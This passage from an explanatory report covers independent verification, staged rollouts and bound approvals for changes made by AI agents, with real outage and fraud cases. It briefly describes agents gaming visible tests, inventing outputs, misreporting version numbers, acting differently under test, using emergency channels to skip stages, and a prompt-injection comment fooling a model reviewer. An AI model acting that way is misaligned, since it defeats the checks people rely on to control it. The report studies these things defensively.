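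*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports better results. At a cost of $2.97, Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of known bugs in proposed code changes, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. That study counted a bug as caught if it appeared among the reviewer's top five findings, whereas Cuadron and Gupta required a single verdict on the whole change. Five findings are useful to an engineer who can check each one, but a gate that blocked every change with a finding would also block a lot of good code. The faulty code in Cuadron and Gupta's test also came from agents that considered it finished, so the more obvious mistakes were probably already gone.

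Having a different model review a change may catch more errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably written. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from a better reviewer rather than from using different models. A cheaper outside model did no better than Opus 4.6. Song also couldn't verify some of the records of the same-model reviews.

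A model judging answers can favour those from its own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) asked four families of older open models to choose between pairs of answers. After adjusting for answer quality, they found that each family favoured its own answers by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two answers also reversed the verdict in 55.4% of cases.

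Doing the same work in a different form can also make two attempts less likely to share an error. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models wrote formal descriptions of what a program should do. On one benchmark, when two descriptions in the same formal language were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 10.1% of the time. Using two different languages cut this to 5.7%. On another benchmark, it fell only from 25.2% to 21.9%.

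### Rules, outside tests and specialists

A fixed rule is the hardest check to mislead, because persuasion can't change its result. The most useful rules are often invariants, conditions that must hold before and after any change. For example, at least two administrators must always be able to sign in, or the money leaving an account must equal the invoices due that day. Such a rule catches even mistakes nobody foresaw, as long as they break the condition. The second rule would miss a payment of the right amount to the wrong supplier.

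Rules also repeat their errors. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined an automatic checker of mathematical answers. For groups of eight answers to the same question, the checker's errors had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight verdicts gave about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero when the checker only had to clean up formatting, and much higher when it had to interpret fractions or square roots. If a rule misreads one kind of transaction, a hundred passes on transactions of that kind are little better evidence than one.

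Tests are more flexible than rules because they run the changed system and compare what it does with what it should do. Their value depends on who wrote them. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the agents declared a task finished when their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. An agent that mistakenly thinks a discount applies before tax will write both the code and the test that way.

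The researchers instead used hidden tests written by the projects' human developers. Each agent worked through chains of 20 requests and, without feedback, completed an average of 51% of the chains. When agents were told after each failure only that "verification failed" and had one chance to repair the work, the average rose to 59%. For the two models tested, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of reporting only that verification had failed. Agents making repairs also more often broke something that had worked before, so a gate should rerun every test after a repair. It should also keep some tests secret, because an agent that has seen a failing test can write code that passes it without fixing the underlying fault.

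A human specialist can supply facts that aren't written down, such as whether a new access rule was meant to shut out contractors. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, agents did worse on large company codebases, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the business or evidence from the running system. People and agents also tended to find different bugs. But specialists are slow and expensive, and colleagues who learned the same procedure can make the same mistake, as happened at Citibank. A company that can run two checks will usually gain more from a specialist and a fixed rule than from two specialists or two models.

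### Reading the system instead of the agent's report

None of these checkers is independent if its evidence comes from the agent. The Directorate's guidance describes a chain of agents in which one invents an output after a partial failure and later agents accept it as true. Cuadron and Gupta found that coding requests that built on an undetected mistake failed about twice as often as those that built on sound work, and that the agents seldom found the original mistake afterwards.

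Suppose an agent reports that it has removed a contractor's access to the payroll files, but it only deleted the contractor from the payroll group, and the contractor can still open the files through a second group. A reviewer who reads the agent's report or log would conclude that the task was complete, because the log accurately records the deletion. A verifier with its own read-only account would find the remaining access by querying the access system for everyone who can open the files.

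The verifier should run queries written by someone other than the agent, against records the agent can't edit. When a change is held back in a private copy, the verifier should inspect that copy directly and work out how it differs from the live system. Cuadron and Gupta's grader is a good model. It ran in a separate environment, took only the code the agent had saved, and ran the hidden tests on it, so an agent's claim to have finished had no effect on the grade.

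Prompt injection can also mislead a verifier that is a language model. For example, a comment in a proposed program could claim that the security team has approved the program. A fixed rule that checks a separate register for the approval would be unaffected by the comment.

### When the evaluator is too generous

A checker can read the right evidence and still score a change too favourably. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) simulated this problem for agents that propose changes to their own instructions, memory or tools. In each campaign, an agent proposed ten updates, each equally likely to be useful or harmful. A useful update improved performance by 0.25 on a scale from zero to one, and a harmful one reduced it by 0.10. But the checker overrated every update by 0.25, so a harmful update appeared to improve performance by 0.15.

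The naive rule averaged the evaluator's scores over 5,000 fresh samples, subtracted a margin for sampling error, and accepted the update if the remaining improvement was at least 0.05. Both rules also required that a second, protected ability had not fallen too far. The naive rule accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. The other three probably had no harmful updates to accept, since the chance of ten useful ones in a row is 1 in 1,024. Increasing the sample size to 80,000 gave the same result, because averaging reduces random error but not bias.

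The evidence-based rule adds a second set of 5,000 samples, scored by both the evaluator and a trusted reference procedure, such as an exact test or a panel of people. The rule uses these samples to estimate how far the evaluator's scores exceed the reference's, takes a cautious upper limit, and subtracts it as well. It accepted no harmful updates in any of the 3,000 campaigns, but it rejected 34.3% of the useful ones, while the naive rule rejected none. The two safety margins total 0.13 to 0.19, most of a useful update's true gain of 0.25. With 20,000 samples in each set, the margins shrank and the rule accepted every useful update.

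Lonkar chose the simulation's numbers, and no real agent was involved. When the evaluator overrated updates by only 0.10, even the naive rule did no harm, because a harmful update then appeared to change nothing. The evidence-based rule also depends on measuring the bias on the right kind of task. In another simulation, the bias measured on the second set of samples was 0.05 when the true bias was 0.25, and the rule accepted harmful updates in all 3,000 campaigns. A company that calibrates its reviewer on routine invoices could similarly underestimate the bias when the agent starts handling foreign suppliers.

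The samples may also cost more than the update is worth. If a person needed twelve minutes to score each one, 5,000 samples would take 1,000 hours and cost $75,000 at the earlier rate. The method is therefore practical mainly for frequent, similar changes with an automatic reference test. A company that migrates its customer database once has no similar past cases from which to measure its reviewer's bias.

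## Releasing a change to a small share first

Some faults get past the simulator, the tests and the reviewers before release. A staged rollout limits the damage from these faults because only a small share, called the canary, receives the change at first. The canary also shows how the change behaves with real users and data, which no simulation can fully reproduce.

### From the canary to everyone

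Suppose an agent has rewritten the part of an online shop that calculates delivery charges, and the shop has 200,000 customers. A deployment program randomly picks 2,000 of them as the canary, who get the new version, and another 2,000 as a control group, who keep the old one. The choice is random because a hand-picked group, such as the shop's own staff, may order differently from other customers. The agent should not choose the canary, because if it misunderstood its own change, it might pick customers the change doesn't affect.

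The program then commits the change for the canary, often with a feature flag, a setting that turns a piece of code on or off for chosen users. The new code is already on every server but runs only for customers whose flag is on, so turning it off doesn't require reinstalling anything. Companies whose software runs on their customers' computers often use deployment rings instead, fixed groups that receive a new version one after another. The security company CrowdStrike sells a sensor, a program that watches computers for attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new sensor software goes to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to all customers, who can choose to stay one or two versions behind.

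The next step is a waiting period, which engineers call "bake time". It must be long enough to include a useful number of orders from the canary and the conditions that matter, such as a weekend or an evening peak. The program then compares the two groups over the same hours, using technical measures, such as pages that fail to load, and business measures, such as abandoned orders and the average delivery charge. Comparing the canary with last week's results would be less reliable, because a sale or a public holiday could create a difference or hide one.

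Finally, the program widens the release to 10% of customers if the results are clearly good, holds it and collects more data if they are unclear, or turns the flag off if they are bad. The shop should set the thresholds before the rollout starts, because people who want to finish a project can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad result. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, which covers changes to agents themselves, makes automatic rollback the default and recommends testing the rollback procedure every quarter.

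Automatic reversal also produces false alarms. If the program tracks 20 independent measures and each has a 5% chance of looking bad by luck, a harmless change has a 64% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Cutting the chance per measure to 1% lowers that to 18%, but the program will then miss more small faults. Turning off the flag stops the new code, but the shop still has to refund anyone it overcharged.

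During the rollout, the old and new versions run side by side, which can cause faults that neither version has alone. Bilal and colleagues note that network devices can pass through an unsafe state if someone updates them in the wrong order, even when the final configuration is correct. In the shop, the new code might store charges in cents while an older billing program reads them as euros, so each version must be able to read the other's data before the rollout begins.

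Agents can also produce many changes a day. If ten changes go to the same 2,000 customers and failed orders rise, nobody can tell which change to reverse. Drawing a new random group of customers for each change makes it possible to separate the changes' effects.

### How many operations a canary needs

If a fault strikes a fraction p of operations, and strikes them independently, the chance that it appears at least once in n operations is

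1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A canary release must process about 3,000 orders to have a 95% chance of exposing a fault that affects 0.1% of them. In general, the number is about 3/p, where p is the fraction of orders affected and is small. A fault that breaks half of all orders has a 97% chance of appearing within the first five. A small canary is therefore best at finding the faults that would cause the largest immediate outage.

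Suppose 5% of the shop's customers order on any day. Customers in the canary then place 100 orders a day, so reaching 3,000 orders takes a month. At the 10% stage, it takes three days. A company that wants to find rare faults has to accept either a long wait or a larger canary.

A fault can also occur without anyone noticing. If 0.5% of orders already fail for other reasons, and the new code raises this to 0.6%, the few extra failures look like chance. To have a 95% chance of detecting the rise, while accepting a false alarm on 5% of harmless changes, the shop needs about 118,000 orders in each group. That is roughly 40 times as many as before, and the 10% stage would take almost four months. But if the fault produces an error message that the old version never produces, about 3,000 orders are enough again, because a single occurrence reveals the fault. Recording errors by type, as well as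 counting them, therefore helps the shop detect such faults sooner.

The formula also assumes that the operations are varied. If a fault affects only orders from abroad, 3,000 domestic orders reveal nothing about it.

### How many people a staged rollout protects

Suppose the agent's code damages the saved addresses of 2% of customers as soon as the shop switches it on for them. Releasing it to all 200,000 customers at once would harm 4,000 of them. The shop instead releases it to 1%, then 10%, then 100% of customers, and each of the first two stages has a 90% chance of catching the fault if it is still there.

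| Outcome | Chance | People harmed | Chance × people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught at 1% | 90% | 40 | 36 |
| Caught at 10% | 9% | 400 | 36 |
| Missed until full release | 1% | 4,000 | 40 |
| Expected number | | | 112 |

Staging reduces the expected number of people harmed from 4,000 to 112. The 90% detection rate at the 10% stage may be optimistic, though, because the program uses the same measures at both stages and they may miss the same fault twice. If the 10% stage catches only half of the faults that got past the canary, the expected number rises to 256. If the measures can't detect the fault, all 4,000 people are still harmed, but later.

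A canary release, which goes to a small share of customers first, often fails to reveal rare faults. If a fault affects one customer in 10,000, there is only an 18% chance that it will affect anyone in a canary group of 2,000. Delayed faults also go undetected when the wait before the wider release is too short. If the new code fails only when processing month-end accounts, a one-day wait on a random date has about a one in thirty chance of including the failure.

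Unmeasured harm is the most worrying kind for access rules, because a canary, like a replay, reveals lost access much more readily than unwanted access. If a new rule mistakenly gives the whole canary office access to the payroll files, nobody gets an error message, and complaints may even fall. A program that checks only errors and complaints would extend the rule to the next office, so the rollout also has to count the people who can open the files.

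### Four changes that reached everyone at once

CrowdStrike, Google Cloud and Cloudflare all release software in stages, but all three have had large outages when another kind of change spread everywhere at once. None of their outage reports mentions an AI agent, so the outages are evidence about how companies release changes, not about how agents behave.

The fullest account of the CrowdStrike outage is the company's own *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Ventrata, a ticketing company affected by the Google Cloud outage, reproduces Google's report in full in its notice *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The table uses BTW Media for the total length and the number of services. Cloudflare published a report after each of its two outages, in November and December 2025.

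| Outage | What spread | Reach | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | A file of detection rules | Millions of Windows computers | Withdrawn after 78 minutes; about 99% of sensors back online ten days later |
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | A usage policy with blank fields | More than 50 services worldwide | About seven and a half hours in total |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | An oversized data file | Most of the network's core traffic | About three hours, with some services affected for longer |
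| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | An instruction to turn off a test tool | 28% of web traffic on the network | 25 minutes |

The CrowdStrike file defined the suspicious behaviour that sensors should detect. The sensor software supplied 20 values for each check, but the file format had 21 fields. Four earlier releases had worked because they accepted anything in the last field, so the sensor never read a 21st value. The July file required a specific value there, so the sensor read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's validation program had approved the file because it was also written for a sensor that supplied 21 values.

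The Hacker News (2024) reported that the file affected millions of devices. Withdrawing it protected only computers that hadn't yet received it. Computers crashed the next time Windows sent the sensor a common type of notification, so a canary release to a few dozen computers would probably have revealed the fault within minutes. CrowdStrike now releases these files to a canary group and then ring by ring, waiting after each stage, and lets customers decide when and where to install them.

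On 29 May, Google added a new check to Service Control, the program that decides whether each request to Google Cloud is within the customer's permissions and limits. Google released the check region by region, but this did not expose a fault in the code, because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy existed, and none did yet. Two weeks later, someone added such a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region. Engineers turned the check off everywhere within 40 minutes, using an off switch they had already built. In one of the largest regions, the restarting programs then overloaded the database, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

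Google says a feature flag would have caught the problem before release. This seems optimistic, because turning on the check in one region would also have revealed nothing until a faulty policy arrived. Google's promise to spread policy data in steps addresses the cause more directly. Google also plans to let requests through when the check breaks ("failing open"). That is reasonable for a usage limit, but a payment approval or an access check should refuse requests when it breaks.

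Cloudflare's November outage began with a permissions change that was being rolled out gradually across a database. The change caused a query to return duplicate entries, so a file used to recognise automated visitors exceeded a limit in the software that read it. A program rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to every machine. Only the updated parts of the database produced bad files, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. In this case, staging the permissions change made the fault harder to diagnose without limiting its reach. A company needs to stage the output that carries a change's effects to users, such as this file.

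The choice of canary would have mattered too. Machines running Cloudflare's newer software returned errors, while those running the older software returned none but gave every visitor the score of a likely bot, so websites that block bots would have turned away real people. A canary that ran only on the older machines and checked only for errors would have missed the problem.

In December, Cloudflare was gradually rolling out an urgent increase in the amount of data its firewall could inspect, to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. Engineers then noticed that an internal test tool couldn't handle the new size, so they turned it off through a separate system that reaches every server within seconds. Turning it off triggered an old bug. Only customers who used both the older software and a particular set of rules lost service, so a canary without such customers would have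 missed this fault as well.

Cloudflare had decided after the November outage to stage changes of this kind, but it hadn't finished the work. InfoQ (2026) describes the plan, under which configuration changes go through the same health checks and automatic rollback as software. Cloudflare announced in *Code Orange* (2026) on 1 May that the programme was complete, but the programme had contributed to another outage on 20 February. According to Cloudflare (2026), that failure came from an attempt to automate a risky manual process for removing customers' internet addresses. Changes meant to make releases safer should therefore also go to a small share first.

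### Fast channels and urgent fixes

In each of these outages, the company had a slow process for releasing software and a fast one for data or settings. People tend to treat a settings change as less risky than new code, though computers act on both. This matters especially for agents because access rules and payment limits are settings. If a company staged only its software, most of an agent's identity changes would not be staged.

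The usual argument for a fast channel is that staging delays urgent fixes, and the delay can do harm. Cloudflare refreshes its bot file every few minutes because attackers change tactics quickly, and a rule that shuts out an intruder shouldn't wait a day for results from the first office. But ordinary changes went through the fast channels as well. None of the four changes that set off these outages was an emergency in itself. CrowdStrike's file was a routine release, and Cloudflare's engineers turned off a tool they didn't need at the time.

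A stage can also be short. The faults that take down a whole network at once usually show themselves on a small number of machines. In December, Cloudflare's automatic alerts led it to declare an incident three minutes after the change went out. An urgent fix could go to 1% of machines for five minutes and 10% for another ten. That delay is worthwhile on average if

q × d × B > L × t

where q is the chance that the fix causes an outage, d is the chance that the short stages catch it, B is the cost of the outage, L is the cost of each minute without the fix and t is the delay in minutes.

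Suppose an open vulnerability costs an average of $1,000 a minute, so a 15-minute delay for staging costs at most $15,000. If one urgent fix in a hundred would cause a $5 million outage, and the short stages catch 90% of those, staging prevents an expected loss of $45,000. If only one in a thousand would, staging prevents an expected loss of $4,500, and the company should release the fix immediately. But engineers make urgent fixes in a hurry, which is a reason to doubt a very low estimate of the outage risk.

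An emergency channel is best used to restore a version that has already run safely everywhere. Turning something off is riskier than it sounds. Cloudflare's December instruction used a "killswitch", which quickly disables a faulty rule. It had worked many times, but never on that type of rule. Google Cloud (2025) reports that a settings change on 19 May 2025 mistakenly disabled a feature flag and led to 8 hours and 42 minutes of disruption. A company should test its off switches on every kind of object it might have to disable.

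Agents shouldn't hold the credentials for the emergency channel. An agent trying to finish a task might use that channel because the ordinary one is slow, which would make the stages optional.

Automatic reversal also has to keep working while the system it protects is down. During Google's outage, some customers' monitoring failed because it ran on Google Cloud, and Google's own status service was down for the first hour. The program that decides whether to reverse a change should run somewhere the change can't affect, and it should treat missing measurements as a failure.

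### Widening an agent's authority

A company can also stage what an agent is allowed to do, which is called graduated autonomy. A rollout tests whether one access rule works, while graduated autonomy tests whether the agent should be allowed to make more rules with less supervision. An agent with a long, good record still needs a canary for its next risky rule, and one successful canary is little reason to stop reviewing the agent's other rules.

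The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend starting agents with limited access and increasing it in phases, while people continue to evaluate them. An agent for access rules might at first only read the rules and answer questions about them. It could then draft edits for an administrator to make, and later make low-risk edits itself, up to a daily limit. AWS puts any increase in an agent's autonomy in its highest risk tier, where both a technical lead and a business owner must approve it.

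The detection formula shows how much experience each step requires. To be 95% confident that an agent gets fewer than one payment in a thousand wrong, a company needs about 3,000 payments in a row without an error, which takes 60 working days at 50 payments a day. Someone also has to check each payment well enough to notice a mistake, because any error they miss will be counted as a correct payment.

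A good record is evidence only about the kind of work that produced it. CrowdStrike partly relied on four successful releases when it sent out the fifth, which was the first to use the faulty field. An agent that has paid 3,000 domestic invoices has shown little about how it handles foreign ones. Changing the model also weakens the record, since the new model may make different mistakes, and AWS puts model changes in the same top tier as increases in autonomy. A trial period can mislead if the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test.

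An agent should lose authority more quickly than it gains it. The agencies recommend rolling back an agent's autonomy and access after failures, and automatically restricting its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. After a destructive mistake, the company could return the agent to read-only access until someone finds the cause. It should do the same for every other agent with the same model and instructions.

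Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, draw on experience with agents at the Advanced Photon Source, a US laboratory where scientists study materials with powerful X-rays. They recommend limiting an agent to approved classes of commands, capping how fast it can send them, and letting a human operator override it immediately. For actions that can't be undone, the software should be able to require an operator's approval. An agent may adapt within approved bounds during an experiment, but its proposed changes to shared knowledge or skills should take effect only after testing and expert review, and the laboratory should be able to reverse them. The paper doesn't report a controlled test of whether these limits prevent accidents.

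Direct evidence on staged rollouts by agents is thin. Bilal and colleagues searched the research on agents in network and IT operations up to 28 August 2026 and found 13 systems that researchers or companies had evaluated on operational work. Eight could only read and analyse. The other five could propose changes or make limited ones, and four of those had carried out actions, mostly in test environments. None of the evaluations followed a change from proposal through independent checking and execution to rollback, and none showed an independently assessed rollback.

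The gap in evidence that the review found for configuration changes extends to managing canaries and recovering from failures. Companies may have tested these steps without publishing the results, and Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that many internal systems go undescribed. For now, the case for staging agents' changes rests mostly on the arithmetic and on experience with ordinary software. A company can gather its own evidence with little effort by releasing a harmless fault to a canary and checking that the rollout stops and reverses.

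### Changes that can't be staged

A company can stage a change only if it can divide the change and accept the loss of the first part. A batch of 500 supplier payments meets both conditions, since the company can send five first and ask those suppliers whether the correct amount arrived. This would reveal a fault that affects the whole batch, such as a misplaced decimal point, but not a single wrong account number among the other 495.

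One large transfer is harder to stage. The company can send one euro first, which shows that the account exists and accepts money. It shows that the supplier owns the account only if the supplier confirms receipt through a phone number the company already had, because a fraudster who supplied the account details would also confirm receipt. Paying in instalments limits the first loss, but the company has to apply its approval threshold to the total.

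Some rules apply to everyone by design. A company might have a single setting that controls whether staff can sign in with passwords, with no way to change it for one office. Such a limit is worth checking. Google's usage limits have to be consistent worldwide, but Google still concluded that it could distribute the data in steps. If there really is only one switch, the company can sometimes get a similar result by moving offices to the new sign-in method one at a time and turning off passwords once nobody uses them.

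A deletion can start with a small share of the data, but that share is permanently lost. In the example above, deleting 1% of customer records as a trial would destroy the records of 2,000 people. The company can instead block all programs from using an old table for a month before erasing it, and watch for failures. If the quarterly tax report turns out to need the table, the company can restore access within minutes. However, a month may be too short to catch a report that runs once a quarter, and the final erasure still affects everyone at once.

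## The human action immediately before an irreversible step

Erasing a table or sending a single large transfer takes full effect at once, however carefully a company staged the work leading up to it. The last control on such a step is a person who acts immediately before it. Someone who agreed hours earlier may have approved a plan the agent has since revised, may not know that the system has changed, or may have seen only part of what the agent was going to do.

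### A deletion list approved at noon

Suppose a company deletes customer accounts that nobody has used for two years. At noon, an agent finds 412 of them and asks a manager for permission to "delete the inactive accounts". The manager reads the list and agrees. The agent schedules the deletion for 2 a.m., when few customers are online.

At 4 p.m., a colleague imports 2,600 customers from a business the company has just bought. The import leaves their sign-in dates blank, and the agent's query treats a blank date as "never signed in". At 5 p.m., one of the original 412 customers signs in, so the query no longer matches that account. At 2 a.m., the agent runs the query again and deletes 3,011 accounts, of which the manager had seen 411.

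If the agent had saved the list at noon and deleted only those accounts, the imported customers would have kept their accounts, but the customer who came back at 5 p.m. would have lost hers. The agent should have deleted only the 411 accounts that were on the manager's list and still inactive at 2 a.m. To do that, the software has to save the list the manager approved and recheck each account on it at the moment of deletion.

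The request might also have covered more than the manager realised. Each account might include data that the list didn't show, such as invoices the company has to keep for the tax office, just as the PocketOS volume included its backups.

A shorter wait reduces the risk. If relevant changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that at least one arrives within t hours of the approval is

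1 − e^(−λt)

If such a change happens every 20 hours on average, the approval has a 50% chance of going out of date during the 14-hour wait until 2 a.m., compared with 0.4% during a five-minute wait. Shortening the wait therefore greatly reduces the risk, but only a recheck at the moment of execution catches the changes that still happen during it.

### The gap between check and use

Programmers call this problem "time of check to time of use". *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to agents that read something in one step and act on it in a later one, assuming nothing has changed in between. An attacker can exploit the gap, and an ordinary import can cause the same harm by accident. *Approved Too Late* (2026) studies approvals given by a language model. It distinguishes between whether an action is acceptable when it is checked and whether the approval is still valid when software applies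 it. This matters at least as much for human approvals, since people usually take longer to answer.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of rechecking on a real database, using sixteen operations such as deleting a file, revoking a role and publishing a set of data. In the main test, a second program changed the records between the check and the write. When the software checked the conditions and then wrote in a separate step, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check. This shows that a check gives no protection against changes that arrive after it. The 45.5% figure isn't an estimate of how often unsafe writes happen in practice, because the researchers chose how often to force a harmful change.

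The remedy is to check and write in one operation that no other program can interrupt. Every design that did this had no unsafe writes under the conditions the researchers had planned for, but the designs differed in how many safe writes they also blocked. Suppose an agent has permission to publish a dataset that passed its quality check. The record's version number goes up if someone adds an audit note, which leaves publishing safe, and also if the data fails a second quality check, which makes publishing unsafe. A guard that compared version numbers blocked 80% of the writes that would have been safe despite a change, while a guard that rechecked the conditions for publishing blocked none of them.

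Every needless block sends another approval request to someone who may already have too many. That favours rechecking conditions, but such a guard can check only the conditions someone has written down. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards outside the written conditions, and the guard blocked none of them. In the deletion example, someone would write down "unused for two years" but probably wouldn't think to add "not imported this afternoon". A sensible compromise is to recheck conditions for frequent steps and, for rare steps where the loss would be severe, to cancel the approval after any change to the records concerned.

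The surrounding software should record which version the approver saw, because the agent may report it wrongly. When Zheng and colleagues let three small models supply the version number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. One of the models, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had been shown in 43.7% of its proposals. When the software kept the number instead, there were no unsafe writes in the same test. A write that rechecked its conditions took a median of only 0.19 milliseconds.

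### What an approval should cover

Du and colleagues recommend tying each approval to a specific target, a specific change and the conditions under which it is valid, then checking all three again before execution. They add that an agent's memory of an earlier approval must not count as authorisation for a later action. For the account deletion, the approval record might look like this.

| Part of the approval | What the manager agrees to |
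|---|---|
| Action | Permanently delete accounts, but keep their invoices |
| Target | The 412 account numbers on the saved list |
| Amount | No more than 412 accounts |
| State of the system | Each account is still unused for two years at the moment of deletion |
| Expiry | Fifteen minutes after approval, and valid once |

The program that carries out the deletion compares the agent's request with this record. It skips any account that has since become active. If the request differs in any other way, or if nobody has answered, the program rejects it. After a mismatch, the agent has to ask again. Singapore's IMDA advises denying an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable, or when the agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers.

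Some products let an approval last much longer. The IMDA's framework describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy can request approval again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks riskier. Permanent permission is convenient for fetching documentation but too loose for anything irreversible, because it relies on software to detect the riskier commands.

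The program that performs the step has to enforce the approval itself. Du and colleagues describe a tool server that moves laboratory equipment as soon as an agent calls it. By design, the server leaves confirmation to the agent's software, so that operators see every request in one place. If someone connects an agent whose software lacks the confirmation step, the equipment moves without review.

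The approver needs enough information to disagree. AWS recommends that the request include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the agent's actions so far. It also recommends logging who decided, when and why. The IMDA wants requests to be short, without long logs or raw data, and warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. A fluent explanation could also persuade the approver to accept a mistake. The shorter version seems better for most requests, with the history one click away.

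### Performing the last step oneself

A user can either approve a step or perform it themselves. If the user approves a purchase, the agent pays with credentials it already has. If the user performs the purchase, the agent fills a shopping basket and hands over the browser, and the user types the card details and presses "pay". OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025, handed control to the user for logins and payment details. The IMDA recommends letting the user take control when entering passwords and other sensitive data.

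Handing the final step to a person is safer because the agent never has the means to complete it. Neither a bug in the approval software nor an injected instruction can release the payment. The user also sees the shop's own page instead of the agent's summary of it. The same arrangement works for databases. The agent prepares the deletion, and an administrator runs it from an account the agent can't use.

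Handing the final payment step to the user doesn't make them careful. The agent chose the shop, the goods and the delivery address, and a user who trusts it may press "pay" without checking any of them. Handing over each payment is also too slow for large batches, such as 500 supplier invoices. People have to approve prepared requests instead, so the binding between the approval and the payment matters more.

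### Payment codes in the European Union

European law already ties an approval to one exact payment. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets rules for the codes that authenticate online payments, for example when a customer confirms a transfer with a fingerprint in the bank's app. The bank must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee. The code works only once and only for that amount and payee, so changing either cancels it. If an agent swaps the supplier's account for another company's after the customer has confirmed, the code no longer works.

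The rule is looser for batches, where the code has to match the total and the list of payees. The text doesn't explicitly require the code to match the amount for each payee. If an agent prepares €50,000 for 20 suppliers and then swaps two of the amounts, the total and the payees stay the same. A company can prevent this by binding the approval to a hash of the whole payment file, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file does. Someone still has to read the file, and one batch might contain thousands of account numbers, according to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA).

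Banks may also skip the code in some cases, including online payments of up to €30, within a running limit of €100 or five payments, and payments to anyone on the customer's list of trusted payees. Adding someone to that list requires a code, so a person should perform that step whenever an agent manages suppliers. Banks may also skip the code on payment systems reserved for businesses, if regulators are satisfied that those systems are equally secure. A company whose agent prepares payments should therefore find out whether its bank asks for a code each time.

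Amendments since 2018 have not changed the link to amount and payee, but the EU is replacing the law on which the regulation is based. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on the new rules in late October 2026, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December 2026 as the provisional date for Parliament's vote. Most of the package would apply 21 months after it enters into force, in late 2028 at the earliest.

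### The Bybit theft

An approval can be bound to one exact transaction and still fail if the approver sees a different transaction on the screen. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that released funds only after several authorised people had signed, and chief executive Ben Zhou was one of them. The thieves had tampered with the software that displayed the transaction, so the signers believed they were approving a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets. The transaction they actually approved gave the thieves control of the wallet.

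At Bybit, the right people signed, their signatures were genuine, and each signature covered one specific transaction, but what their software showed them was false. The staff who approved Citibank's Revlon payment misunderstood their software.

No AI agent was involved, but a company that lets an agent write its own approval requests creates the same weakness. If the agent describes a payment as "monthly hosting, €900" but sends the bank a request for €9,000, the approver sees only the description. The approval screen should therefore show the amount and payee from the request that will actually run. For very large sums, a second device with different software should decode the same request, so that tampering with one display isn't enough to deceive the approver. The EU regulation serves a similar purpose by requiring banks to protect the integrity of the information they show the payer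 during authentication.

### Mandates for agents that pay

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for purchases made by AI agents. According to The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*, Google has transferred it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards. The transfer came with version 0.2.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two signed records, called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for that basket.

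1. The merchant signs a description of the final basket and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", which is a screen that the user can rely on.
3. The user reads the basket and the price there, and signs.
4. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment mandate and releases a payment credential to the agent.
5. The merchant checks that the signed basket is the one it offered, and takes the payment.

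Both mandates contain a hash of the basket, so the user's signature no longer matches if the price or the goods change later. The trusted surface has to run on ordinary code, without a language model. This prevents the agent from describing its own purchase to the person approving it, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who tampered with the surface itself, as happened at Bybit.

Version 0.1 of AP2 covered only purchases made with the user present, while version 0.2 also covers purchases made in the user's absence. For those, the user signs "open" mandates in advance, which AP2 defines as constraints such as a budget or the permitted payment cards. When the agent finds a basket that meets the constraints, it signs the final, "closed" mandates with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check the basket against the constraints, again in ordinary code.

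In this mode, nobody acts immediately before the payment. Suppose a user signs a mandate for two concert tickets costing up to €180 in total. The agent could buy two non-refundable seats behind a pillar, and every check would pass. The constraints limit the loss to €180 but don't ensure a good purchase. This mode seems acceptable for small purchases where the user would tolerate any result within the limits, but unsuitable for anything large and irreversible.

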